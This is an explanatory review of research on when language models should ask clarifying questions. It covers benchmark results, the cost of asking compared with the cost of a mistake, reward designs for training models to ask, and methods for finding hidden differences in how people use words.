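A question may take up more time than the one minute in the example. It can interrupt other work, and if an agent asks one at midnight and waits for an answer, the user may lose a whole night's progress. Losing eight hours to avoid a 30-minute mistake would never be worthwhile. But the agent doesn't have to stop while it waits. The 2025 *Model Spec* recommends asking and starting on preliminary work at the same time. An agent can also collect its questions and ask them together before the user leaves.

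People tolerate frequent interruptions from each other. Cross-linguistic research found that people in spoken conversation stop to repair a misunderstanding about every 84 seconds on average (cited in Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026, *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*). Asking "the light blue one?" aloud takes a second or two. Reading and typing take longer, so users may be less patient with a chatbot.

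A second objection is that users often can't explain what they mean. If the assistant asks what "appealing" means, the user may say "fun", which is just as unclear. Since people overestimate how many others share their concepts, they may also think the question is silly. This is a good argument against asking for definitions, but people can often judge a case even when they can't define a word. The assistant could ask the manager, "Should the list include someone who ordered last month but whose account status is 'suspended'?" The manager can answer yes or no, and either answer rules out at least one of the two readings. Asking about someone who hasn't ordered for three years and whose account is closed would be useless, because both readings include that customer.

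The third objection is that many differences don't matter. A model can sometimes check this by carrying out the task under each reading and comparing the results. If the results match, it doesn't need to ask, but it should also consider how the user will use the work. The two definitions of January revenue discussed earlier differ only if there are refunds. If the data has none, the model doesn't need to ask a user who wants a single figure, but it should ask one who wants a query to run every month, because later months may include refunds.

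Together, these objections are strong against asking by default but weaker against asking selectively. They also raise the standard for a good question, which must be about a difference that matters and be one the user can answer.

### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* seems to provide the clearest evidence that models ask too rarely. The researchers had ten models answer 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and separately judge whether each question was ambiguous. Most models labelled the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when answering, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

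Adding relevant Wikipedia passages from a search reduced the already small number of clarifying questions the models asked, although it raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. It also didn't make the models better at recognising ambiguous questions. The researchers suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. A passage about one film called *Annie* contains an answer to "Who played Annie?" without showing which film the user had in mind.

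The models may know less than the title suggests. Most of them did noticeably worse on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, because they called too many questions ambiguous. Suppose a model labels 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones as ambiguous. About 61% of the questions it labels would then be ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of the whole set, so the label would barely help identify ambiguous questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and was right about 90% of the time on clear questions but only 15% to 27% on ambiguous ones.

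It's also unclear whether the models should have asked. A user might need 20 seconds to correct a wrong reading of a trivia question by replying "no, the 1982 film". If a clarifying question takes the user 10 seconds, asking saves time only when the model is less than 50% sure of its reading. For many of these questions, the best reply would be an answer that states its assumption or covers several readings. The study's categories don't separate such replies from silent guesses, so the 5% figure measures how rarely models ask but not how often they choose badly.

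The researchers compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. Models attributed the ambiguity to shared names too often and overlooked differences of scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A user and a model who draw the boundaries of a word differently disagree about scope, so the models may be worst at noticing the kind of ambiguity that most resembles a concept mismatch.

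All ten models are old by current standards. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1, and the Claude models were version 3.5.

### Who clarifies in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations with OpenAI models from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection. It used GPT-4o-mini to label each message, for example as a clarification, a correction or a follow-up question. Users clarified in 6% of their messages and models in 2%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that people clarify three times as often as models.

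The threefold gap is between users and models, and users have more to clear up if the model keeps misunderstanding them. The researchers also analysed conversations in which a person played the assistant, and these human assistants clarified in only 2% of their messages too. So the gap doesn't show that a person in the model's place would clarify more often.

The human assistants did ask more follow-up questions than the models. These questions seek more information rather than clarify what someone meant. Users asked 1.7 times as many follow-ups as human assistants, but 15.6 times as many as models. The two kinds of question are hard to tell apart, and the researchers often disagreed at first about which was which. For example, a human assistant who asks "What kind of food would you like?" may be preventing a misunderstanding, even though the question counts as a follow-up.

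Models often wrote more where a human assistant might ask a question. The researchers judged that 45% of the models' messages gave more than the user had reasonably requested, compared with 5% of the human assistants'. A long reply, like offering two versions, can cover several readings of a request, but the user has to read it all. Models also acknowledged requests more often than people did, which can make users think the model has understood when it hasn't.

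These habits seem to leave users with much of the work of fixing misunderstandings. Corrections and rewordings made up about 23% of users' messages to models and 7% of their messages to human assistants. In WildChat, almost 11% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of something the user had asked within the previous half hour. A user's message had a 12% chance overall of being a correction or something similar, but a 30% chance if the user's previous message had been one. This doesn't prove that the first misunderstanding caused the second, because some tasks are harder to explain.

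The human and model conversations involved different tasks, so the differences between them are only suggestive. Still, the corrections show that skipping a question often just moves the interruption from before the work to after it. To test models on realistic requests, the team built RIFTS, a set of about 1,800 tasks from the logs, only some of which call for a question. Most leading models at the time did poorly on it.

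### When a mistake spoils the whole task

Asking is more clearly worthwhile in long searches, where an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, most of them in Chinese. Each question requires several steps and contains one to three points (463 in total) where the agent needs information from the user. At each step the agent can search, ask or answer. If it asks a useful question, a model playing the user gives it a clue the researchers prepared in advance.

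The researchers created most of these points by making a description vaguer, so that it fitted several people, works or versions. In about a quarter of cases, they added a factual error instead. Another 11% involve different standards for ranking or evaluating something, the closest the test comes to concept mismatch. For example, a user and an agent could both understand "the most successful film" but measure success differently.

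The researchers first tested the agents without any hint that a question might be unclear, then repeated the test with a prompt that warned about ambiguity and told the agents to ask when necessary. The table shows some of the results and the average for the ten models that completed both versions.

| Model | Final answers correct: no warning | Final answers correct: warning | Detection F1: no warning | Detection F1: warning | Questions per task: no warning | Questions per task: warning |
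|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40.8% | 53.1% | 64.5% | 75.6% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% | 68.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 16.0% | 51.8% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Average of ten models | 28.6% | 33.7% | 45.3% | 64.9% | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The tasks contain an average of 2.2 unclear points, so the models asked about one question for every four unclear points without a warning and one for every two with a warning. The warning raised detection F1 by about 20 percentage points but final accuracy by only five, partly because the agent usually has to get several points right. An agent that resolves two out of three may still give a wrong final answer. The effect also varied widely between models. With the warning, Gemini's accuracy rose by 12 points, while Claude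 asked nearly twice as many questions and became slightly less accurate.

Knowing when to ask and asking well were separate skills. Without a warning, Qwen3.6-Max rarely asked, but 89.5% of its questions moved the search forward. MiniMax M2.7 asked about nine times as often, but only 60.7% of its questions moved the search forward.

The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that, at the unclear points, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly before guessing. Each task has up to three such points, so these differences compound. If success at each point were independent, an agent that always asked would get through every unclear point in about 86% of the tasks, compared with about 31% for one that always guessed.

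If we take the first two figures at face value, asking a question raises the chance of success by 37 percentage points. By the rule above, a one-minute question would be worth asking whenever a mistake wastes more than about 2.7 minutes, and a failed research task usually wastes much more.

The true benefit is probably different, because the agents chose when to ask. Better models may ask more often, and agents may search longest at the hardest points, which would make repeated searching look worse than it is. The simulated user also always has a helpful clue ready, unlike many real users. A fairer measure is how much accuracy rises when the question is clear from the start, which was 27 to 40 percentage points, according to The Decoder. So the missing information matters a great deal, though this result doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy a real conversation would recover.

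Models were best at spotting factual errors, which produce an obvious contradiction during the search. They had more trouble with descriptions that fit several things and with differing standards, because several answers can seem fine without contradicting each other. A concept mismatch is hard to spot for the same reason. An agent that ranks films by ticket sales will find plenty of sources that support its list, but nothing in them will show that the user was thinking of awards.

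The models in this test came out in late 2025 or the first half of 2026, and developers have since replaced some of them. The Decoder notes that Anthropic meant Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to the version tested here, to flag uncertainty more often. Newer models may not ask more often in long searches, though, since a model can express doubt in its final answer without consulting the user.

### Do models ask about the right cases?

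How often a model asks matters less than whether it asks when it would otherwise be wrong. Ali and colleagues tested this with a game in which a speaker describes one of three grids of coloured squares and the listener must pick it out. The descriptions came from an earlier experiment with human players, who succeeded 92% of the time. Colour words raise a problem very like concept mismatch. A speaker who says "Middle square is dark purple" may draw the line between dark and light purple in a different place from the listener.

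Each model first played without the option to ask. The researchers had it answer every item five times, took the majority answer, and measured its confidence by the share of answers that matched it. They then told the models to ask whenever they were uncertain.

GPT-5-mini asked about 13% of the items, and it chose them fairly well. It asked about 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones. Its earlier answers had been right on 71% of the items it asked about and 91% of all items, which implies about 94% on the items it didn't ask about. These choices make sense if asking a question is between 6% and 29% as bad as making a mistake. In the earlier example, where the figure is about 3%, GPT-5-mini should have asked about the remaining items too, unless it could identify the few it would get wrong.

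The same items show that the earlier example of an overconfident model was realistic. GPT-5-mini's five answers to them agreed 96% of the time on average, but the majority answer was right only 71% of the time. Its decision to ask was therefore a better warning than the agreement between its answers, which would have missed many of these mistakes.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked more often, about 24% of the time, but hardly more often about difficult items than easy ones. In the same sample of about 500 items, its earlier answers were right 78% of the time on the items it asked about and 77% overall. In the full dataset of nearly 12,000 items, the figures were 63% and 71%, so it was only somewhat more likely to ask about items it had got wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked, even though it got nearly half the items wrong.

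Many of the larger Qwen model's questions were also useless. One researcher read all 116 and judged that only 42% were relevant to the task. A typical poor question was "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", from which the speaker can't tell what was unclear. The researcher answered the relevant questions and gave a better description in response to the others. The model's accuracy on these items still fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose. In the rule, r was about zero for this model, so no question would have been worth asking.

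The game used only the speaker's first description. The original human players had 60 rounds together to develop shared names for colours and patterns, but the models did not. The results also cover only three models, one of them small and two from an older generation, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems.

A developer could use a separate measure of uncertainty to decide when a model should ask, instead of leaving the decision to the model. The measure should reflect doubt about what the user meant, since asking the user can't resolve doubt about the facts. Zhang and Choi proposed such a measure in *Clarify When Necessary* (2025). Their method has a model write a clarifying question and simulate the answers users might give. It then groups answers that express the same intention and calculates the entropy across the groups, as semantic entropy does for answers to a factual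 question.

A model that is sure which film the user means but unsure when it came out would score close to 0, so it would look up the date instead of asking.

Entropy doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A request to send coupons to inactive customers and a request to delete their accounts could have the same entropy, although only the second justifies a question at almost any level of doubt. The developer would have to specify the potential harm separately. A model also generates the simulated users, so if it has learned that "inactive" nearly always refers to account status, they will agree on that meaning and the entropy will be low.

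## How are models trained to ask clarifying questions?

Models often answer when they should ask, partly because of how developers train them. In ordinary preference training, raters compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they prefer. *STaR-GATE* (2024), an early attempt to train models to ask questions, notes that this approach optimises one reply at a time. A clarifying question helps only after the user answers it, so a rater who judges the reply alone sees the drawback of asking but not the benefit. According to *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), raters may even find a wrong or long-winded answer more helpful than a question.

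Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), researchers gave Mistral 7B increasing amounts of preference training and measured how closely its use of clarifying questions matched people's. Agreement fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78. Mistral 7B is now several generations old, so current models may respond differently.

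One approach is to judge a reply by how well the conversation goes after it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method that continues the conversation with simulated users before choosing between two replies. Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?" and each has a different film in mind. An immediate answer satisfies one of them, while asking which film they mean lets the model satisfy all three, so the method selects the question. If the two replies do equally well, it selects the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

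The earlier *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) used prompts instead of training. It had GPT-3 models label each question as ambiguous or clear, write a clarifying question only for the ambiguous ones, and answer after seeing the reply. This greatly improved accuracy on a mixture of ambiguous and clear trivia questions. Telling the models to ask when necessary helped only slightly, because they rarely asked. A language model played the user, with the unambiguous version of the question in its prompt. Later training methods depend on simulated users of this kind, because they need far more conversations than people could reasonably supply.

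### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Most recent methods remove part of a complete request and reward the model for recovering the missing part. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to image generation, using long written descriptions of photographs as the complete requests. It trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to prepare the requests, simulate the user and judge the results.

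Suppose a description reads: "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa under a window. Rain runs down the glass. There is a blue mug on the floor, and the dog wears a green collar."

1. Gemini splits the description into separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each one, such as "Is the sofa red?"
2. It hides some of the details, choosing at random but favouring important ones. Here it hides the sofa's colour, the rain, the mug and the collar.
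3. It turns the remaining details into an ordinary request, "Draw a brown dog sleeping on a sofa under a window." The trainee sees only this.
4. The trainee asks four questions, one for each hidden detail, although it doesn't know in advance how many there are. It asks about the sofa's colour, the weather, anything on the floor and the dog's breed.
5. The simulated user has the full description but answers only what the trainee asks. It mentions the red sofa, the rain and the blue mug. It can't give a breed, because the description doesn't include one.
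6. The trainee writes a new description for the image generator.
7. Gemini runs the checks for the four hidden details. Three pass, so the reward is 3/4, or 0.75.

The trainee makes 32 attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts score 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the average is 0.50. Training then makes the first attempt's questions more likely and the last one's less likely. A detail that the trainee can easily guess will appear in most attempts and raise the average too, so guessing it earns little credit. This technique is called group relative policy optimisation, and most of the other studies below use it or a close variant.

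When Qwen3-8B could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When the decision was left to it, it asked too few and recovered fewer of the details, probably because it had practised only with a fixed number of questions and had never had to decide whether another one was worthwhile.

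### Scoring what a reply adds

A reward for the final result can't show which question helped. In the example, the question about the dog's breed gets the same credit as the three useful ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, propose a method called CIGAsk that scores each question by what the user's reply adds. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, calculates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply:

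gain = ln P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. It then adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the training data labels the request as ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| **Clear request** | −0.30 | 0 |

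The reward also includes a score from 0 to 1 for how much the final answer's wording overlaps with the right answer.

For example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The user wants the 2019 figure, and the frozen model gives it a probability of, say, 30%. If the trainee asks "Which year?" and the reply raises the probability to 90%, the gain is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3, or about 1.10, which adds 0.33 to the reward. The trainee also gets 0.30 for asking about an ambiguous request and 1 for the correct answer, for a total of 1.63.

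If the trainee asks "Could you provide more context?", the user may just repeat the request. The probability then stays at 30%, so the question earns only the 0.30 bonus. Guessing the wrong year without asking scores −0.30. These totals show which behaviour the reward favours, but training rescales the scores for questions and final results separately before combining them.

The bonus also affects how likely ambiguity must be before a model should ask. If a request has probability q of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.30 × (2q − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.30 × q, so asking is better when q is above one third. The rewards for a good answer will often lower that threshold, but it could still be much higher than the one in 30 that made sense for a one-minute question and a 30-minute mistake. The bonus is the same for every request, however much harm a mistake would do.

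Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar formula without labels for ambiguity. They measure how much the question and reply raise the probability of a written statement of the user's goal, averaged over its tokens so that longer goals don't count for more. Ideally, the reward would be the expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the goal before asking − expected uncertainty after the reply

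Calculating this would mean considering every possible goal and reply, so the researchers use the change in probability of the one goal they know. Not asking a question scores zero. An irrelevant question can score below zero, because the extra text can make the goal harder to predict. The simulated user gives information only in response to specific questions. If it revealed the goal whenever the model being trained asked anything, training would reward vague questions.

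Deng and colleagues use the model being trained to do the scoring, so that the reward reflects its own uncertainty, while Li and colleagues use a frozen copy. When Li and colleagues tried scoring with the model being trained, answer overlap fell from 0.80 to 0.61, and the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous requests. The two teams used different tasks, so it isn't clear why this way of scoring hurt one method but not the other.

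### Checklists, answerable questions and judges

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a checklist, or rubric, to reward clarifying questions. For their benchmark, AskBench, a model removes or blurs details in exam-style questions and lists what is missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. They prepare their training questions the same way. The model being trained gets 0.8 points for asking about some of the missing details and 1 for asking about all of them in a single message. It loses 0.8 for a question that matches nothing on the list and 2 for answering too early. It gets 1 for a correct final answer and loses 1 for a wrong one.

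Using a checklist like this assumes that every missing item is equally important and that the user can supply it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested both assumptions by removing different kinds of information from real reports of software problems and having a coding agent attempt the repairs. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with full reports to 23.7% with incomplete ones.

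They then estimated how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, which average the difference an item makes when it is added to different combinations of the others. Descriptions of the error ranked first and implementation details second, although the margins of error overlap. The researchers conclude that the information people most often leave out isn't the most useful. That conclusion is shaky because the paper's text and table differ on which kind is missing most often.

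To estimate what users can answer, the researchers checked whether the full report contained the information a question asked for. Users could often share a stack trace, which shows where a program failed, but not the order in which the program's internal components run. The reward averages four scores: whether the questions avoid repeating what the report already covers, whether they are varied and specific, whether the user can answer them, and how important the information is. Without the answerability score, the agent fixed 24.4% of the problems, barely more than the 22.4% it fixed without asking anything. With all four scores, it fixed 36.8%.

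*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which gives the model credit for using the right format and for asking questions that a judge model rates as relevant, clear and specific. Such a judge assesses how good a question looks without measuring what the user's reply contributes. When Deng and colleagues tried a judge's ratings as the reward, their agent succeeded on 8.0% of airline tasks, compared with 14.3% without any questions and 17.3% with their own reward. There were only 50 airline tasks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that questions a judge rates highly can be unhelpful.

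### How much training helps, and whether it causes over-asking

The studies use different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Measure | Baseline | After training | Effect on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M R and colleagues | Hidden details recovered | 27.7% (untrained) | 78.2% | Asked too little when free to stop |
| Li and colleagues | Answer overlap | 0.58 (supervised training only) | 0.80 | Asked about 26% of clear requests, up from 0% |
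| Zhao and colleagues | Correct answers | 33.2% (untrained) | 61.5% | Answered 62.5% of clear tasks directly, down from 100% |
| Deng and colleagues | Tasks completed, average of five agents | 23.6% (no questions) | 27.3% | Asked 1.2 questions per task |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Software problems fixed | 35.6% (GPT-5 asks) | 36.8% | Asked 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1 |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Bookings and similar tasks completed | 25.6% (untrained) | 46.2% | Conversations fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8; no penalty for needless questions |

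CIGAsk's trained version of Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous financial questions and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, so at that rate about 61% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Gemma 2 9B, trained the same way, asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, so about 17% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Over-asking therefore depends on the model as well as the reward. It can also happen without any training. When a prompt let the untrained Qwen2.5-7B choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones.

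The bonus had the largest effect on how often the model asked clarifying questions. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. Removing the score for the user's reply affected this rate less, but made the model's answers worse.

Li and colleagues also tested the model on ordinary trivia and found that it asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in another. They see this as evidence of restraint. But the second set comes from the same source as a dataset in which they count 79% of questions as ambiguous, so the model may have asked too rarely.

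Zhao and colleagues' model learned to ask clarifying questions more often even when nothing was missing. Every training question lacked information or, in a second version of the method, contained a false claim, so the model never trained on complete requests. It scored 62.5% for answering clear tasks directly, but that score may come from only about eight tasks, since all the scores on this measure are multiples of one eighth.

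Asking better questions doesn't explain all of the model's improvement in accuracy. After training, its score on medical questions with no missing information rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, so it had also become better at answering exam questions. A more direct measure of its ability to ask is how often it obtained every missing item before answering, which rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

The gain reported by Deng and colleagues looks small partly because the agents struggled with the tasks even when they knew what the user wanted. The Qwen3-8B agent completed 15.4% of tasks without any questions and only 18.0% when it had the user's full goal from the start. Questions from the trained model raised its success rate to 17.8%, almost as high as having the full goal did. Training also made the question-asking model more selective, reducing its questions from 4.2 per task to 1.3.

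In the software study, the trained model and GPT-5 did about equally well, differing by only three of the 250 problems. The advantage of training was that the user had fewer questions to answer, though only 37% of the trained model's questions were answerable. The study included no complete reports, so there was no way to test for over-asking.

Models can sometimes learn to ask without a special reward. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of conversations, one in which the assistant asked the necessary questions and succeeded, and one in which it didn't ask and failed. The trained model completed 45.7% of tasks, almost the same as the 46.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

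These studies trained only small models, with at most 9 billion parameters. They show that training can substantially improve how small models ask clarifying questions, but they don't show how much it would improve the best current models.

### Do the questions help real people?

Simulated users may be more patient and precise than people, so a method that works with them could fail in practice. M R and colleagues tested this with 76 people. In each of six rounds, participants looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered questions from the trained or untrained model for as long as they liked.

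Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. Rounds with the trained model were about a minute and a half shorter, although its questions were longer. The final image was more similar to the photograph than an image generated from the participant's first prompt, by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 means identical.

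The study is good evidence that skills learned from a simulated user can carry over to people. But the gains in similarity were small, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants were more satisfied with the images. Both models asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped, so the experiment didn't test whether they ask at the right times. Participants could also check the photograph whenever they wanted, while someone who wants an "appealing" poster has no picture to check.

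### Why this training may not reveal a differing concept

These methods mostly hide facts that the user and the model would understand in the same way once stated. In a sample of 50 AskBench questions, the missing facts included quantities, constraints, time periods, names and medical background. A model could therefore do well in this training without learning to notice when a user means something different by a familiar word. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of the studies tested it.

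Suppose the complete request is "List the inactive customers in the northern region as a spreadsheet." The training process might hide the region and the format from the trainee but leave in the word "inactive." If the trainee asks what "inactive" means, the simulated user has no definition to give, so the trainee uses up a turn without gaining any information. It would lose 0.8 under the AskBench reward, or 0.30 under CIGAsk if the data labelled the request as clear. Training could therefore discourage a model from asking about the meaning of ordinary words.

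Adding a definition to the complete request and then hiding that definition from the trainee would give it a reason to ask. But if a language model writes the definition, it may choose the meaning the trainee already assumes, such as that an inactive account is one whose status isn't "active". The trainee could then guess correctly without asking, so the hidden definitions need to differ from the ones it would usually assume.

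The choice of models in these studies makes this problem more likely. Deng and colleagues use the probabilities of the model being trained as its reward. In *SpeakRL*, Claude Sonnet 4 generated the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user in the tests. Using another company's model may not help much, because models' associations with abstract nouns resemble each other's more than people's, and different models often make the same mistakes with redefined words.

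Some evidence suggests that shared concepts don't explain the reported gains. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a model of the trainee's own family and size, answer overlap fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. A larger change would be likely if the results depended on how similar the two models were. But the hidden items were details such as a year or a type of expense, which both simulated users could read from their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the user and the trainee disagreed about what a word meant.

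The method that judges replies by later turns avoids part of the problem, because its simulated users expect answers supplied by human annotators, and those can reflect readings that a model wouldn't think of. But the annotators are still interpreting ambiguous questions, and they don't necessarily differ in how they use ordinary words.

Questions about details can also reveal a differing concept by accident. M R and colleagues quote a 1995 example from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, in which two people discuss what they mean by a "city scene". One imagines skyscrapers, cars and smog, while the other imagines landscaped greenery and colourful people. A model that asks whether the picture should include skyscrapers, just to fill in a detail, would still uncover the difference. To uncover a different concept of "inactive customers", a model would have to ask about the date of the last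 order, but a model that defines "inactive" by account status has little reason to ask that.

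## Can a model be trained to find differences that nobody has voiced?

Two people can say that they use a word differently only if they know it. If they don't, their conversation looks like agreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it. The engineer agrees. A week later, the lead expects the engineer to know the client's old code, which was written for the original Lua version of Torch, but the engineer has been studying the modern PyTorch. Asking them beforehand whether they disagreed would not have helped, because both would have said no.

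People can miss even obvious signs of a misunderstanding. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by instant message about a cartoon. Four times in 15 minutes, the software connected each student for 30 seconds to a stranger who was discussing a different cartoon. Depending on the analysis, 27% to 42% of the students didn't realise this had happened. The samples were small, and 6 of the 20 students whose chats were left alone wrongly thought they had talked to a stranger. But outside readers correctly identified 35 of the 40 altered transcripts, so most contained visible signs of a problem, unlike the conversation about Torch.

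A difference is especially hard to notice when one person makes a distinction that the other doesn't. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) studied 128 conversations in which a guide describes a route to a partner whose map is slightly different. They used GPT-5 to label how each person interpreted about 13,000 references to landmarks. Complete misunderstandings were rare, but the two interpretations tended to diverge when the guide's map showed two of something, such as parked vans, and the partner's showed only one, so the partner had no reason to ask which one the guide meant.

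Users of AI systems often don't report problems either. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. In one common type, the "silent mismatch", the reply serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither side mentions the difference.

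The 79% is high partly because most of these conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message in which the user could complain. In longer conversations, the figure was 50%. When newer models answered 2,000 of the single-message requests, the failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user had seen the new replies.

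### When people argue about a word

People do voice some differences. Football fans who argue about how many long-range goals Lionel Messi has scored may discover that only some of them count every shot from outside the penalty area as long-range. Linguists call such an exchange a word meaning negotiation. It begins with a trigger, the use of a word that causes trouble. Then someone questions the word with a remark called an indicator, such as "What do you mean by long range?" The speakers then negotiate the meaning.

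Some of these exchanges start because a person doesn't understand a word, and others because people disagree about what it should mean. Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues found in *Le corpus NeWMe* that lack of understanding was the more common cause in speech, and disagreement in online debates.

In *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025) trained models to spot these indicators. The best reached an F1 of 0.49, while three open language models that were only prompted scored at most 0.12. Most of the training examples came from searches for phrases such as "what do you mean by". In conversations that contained none of these phrases, only about 4 of the 164 flagged remarks that the team checked were real indicators.

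Even a perfect detector of this kind would find only differences that somebody has already noticed. The engineer never asks "Which Torch?", so there is no indicator to detect. An alternative is to look, before anyone complains, for words likely to cause trouble. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025), in *Potentially Problematic Word Usages and How to Detect Them*, review measures that might help, but note that no previous work had tried to capture the whole problem.

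### Questions that people answer separately

Liu and colleagues look for hidden differences in people's answers to new questions instead of in the conversation. A model reads the transcript and a short public description of each participant, then writes a few multiple-choice questions, which the participants answer separately. For the Torch conversation, it might write "Which code should the engineer be ready to debug next week?" with the client's Lua code and a PyTorch project as options. If the lead and the engineer choose differently, their answers reveal a difference that neither knew about.

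In the paper's notation, cᵢ(ι) is what participant i would commit to on issue ι. The hidden disagreements are the issues on which two participants' commitments differ:

cᵢ(ι) ≠ cⱼ(ι)

This has the same form as the mismatch between a user and a model, u(x) ≠ m(x), with issues in place of cases. With multiple-choice answers, a computer can check whether two people picked the same option. But a difference between their views stays hidden unless the model puts those views in different options.

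To score models on this task, the researchers needed conversations whose hidden disagreements they already knew. They had GPT-5.4 write them in two steps:

1. It took the title and abstract of a scholarly paper and invented a work meeting on the subject. It gave each of the two participants a public role, private goals and unstated assumptions, and planted two to four disagreements between them. At least one had to involve a term that the two used for different things.
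2. It wrote the conversation, along with each speaker's private thoughts. Neither speaker could spell out a disputed meaning aloud.

GPT-5.4 also graded the results, and the researchers discarded any that failed twice. The finished dataset, IoA-Suite, has 1,200 conversations for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing.

In one test conversation, a product manager and a data scientist at a firm that detects insider trading agree to reduce "redundant output". The manager means multiple alerts that give analysts the same information, but the data scientist means duplicate links in the network of people and trades that the software builds.

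During scoring, Gemini 3 Flash plays each participant, with access to that person's private goals, assumptions and thoughts. When the two answers differ, GPT-5.4 checks that the difference is real and not a product of the wording, that the speakers haven't already discussed it, and that no earlier question has covered it. A question that passes these checks and matches a planted disagreement counts as a hit. Questions that fail a check, or that both participants answer the same way, lower precision. Questions that reveal a real but unplanted difference don't affect the score.

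In the insider-trading conversation, the trained model wrote five questions. Four of them each revealed one of the four planted disagreements, and the fifth repeated an earlier one. Precision was therefore 4/5, recall was 4/4 and F1 was 0.89. GPT-5.4 wrote twelve questions and scored zero. Three matched planted disagreements, but the filter classified these as already visible in the conversation. It had classified the same disagreements as hidden when the trained model asked about them, so scores for single conversations are unreliable.

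### What the training achieved

The table shows average F1 scores on the test conversations, as percentages.

| Model | Lists the disagreements directly | Writes questions | Writes questions, knowing private goals and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | Not reported | 51.8 | Not reported |

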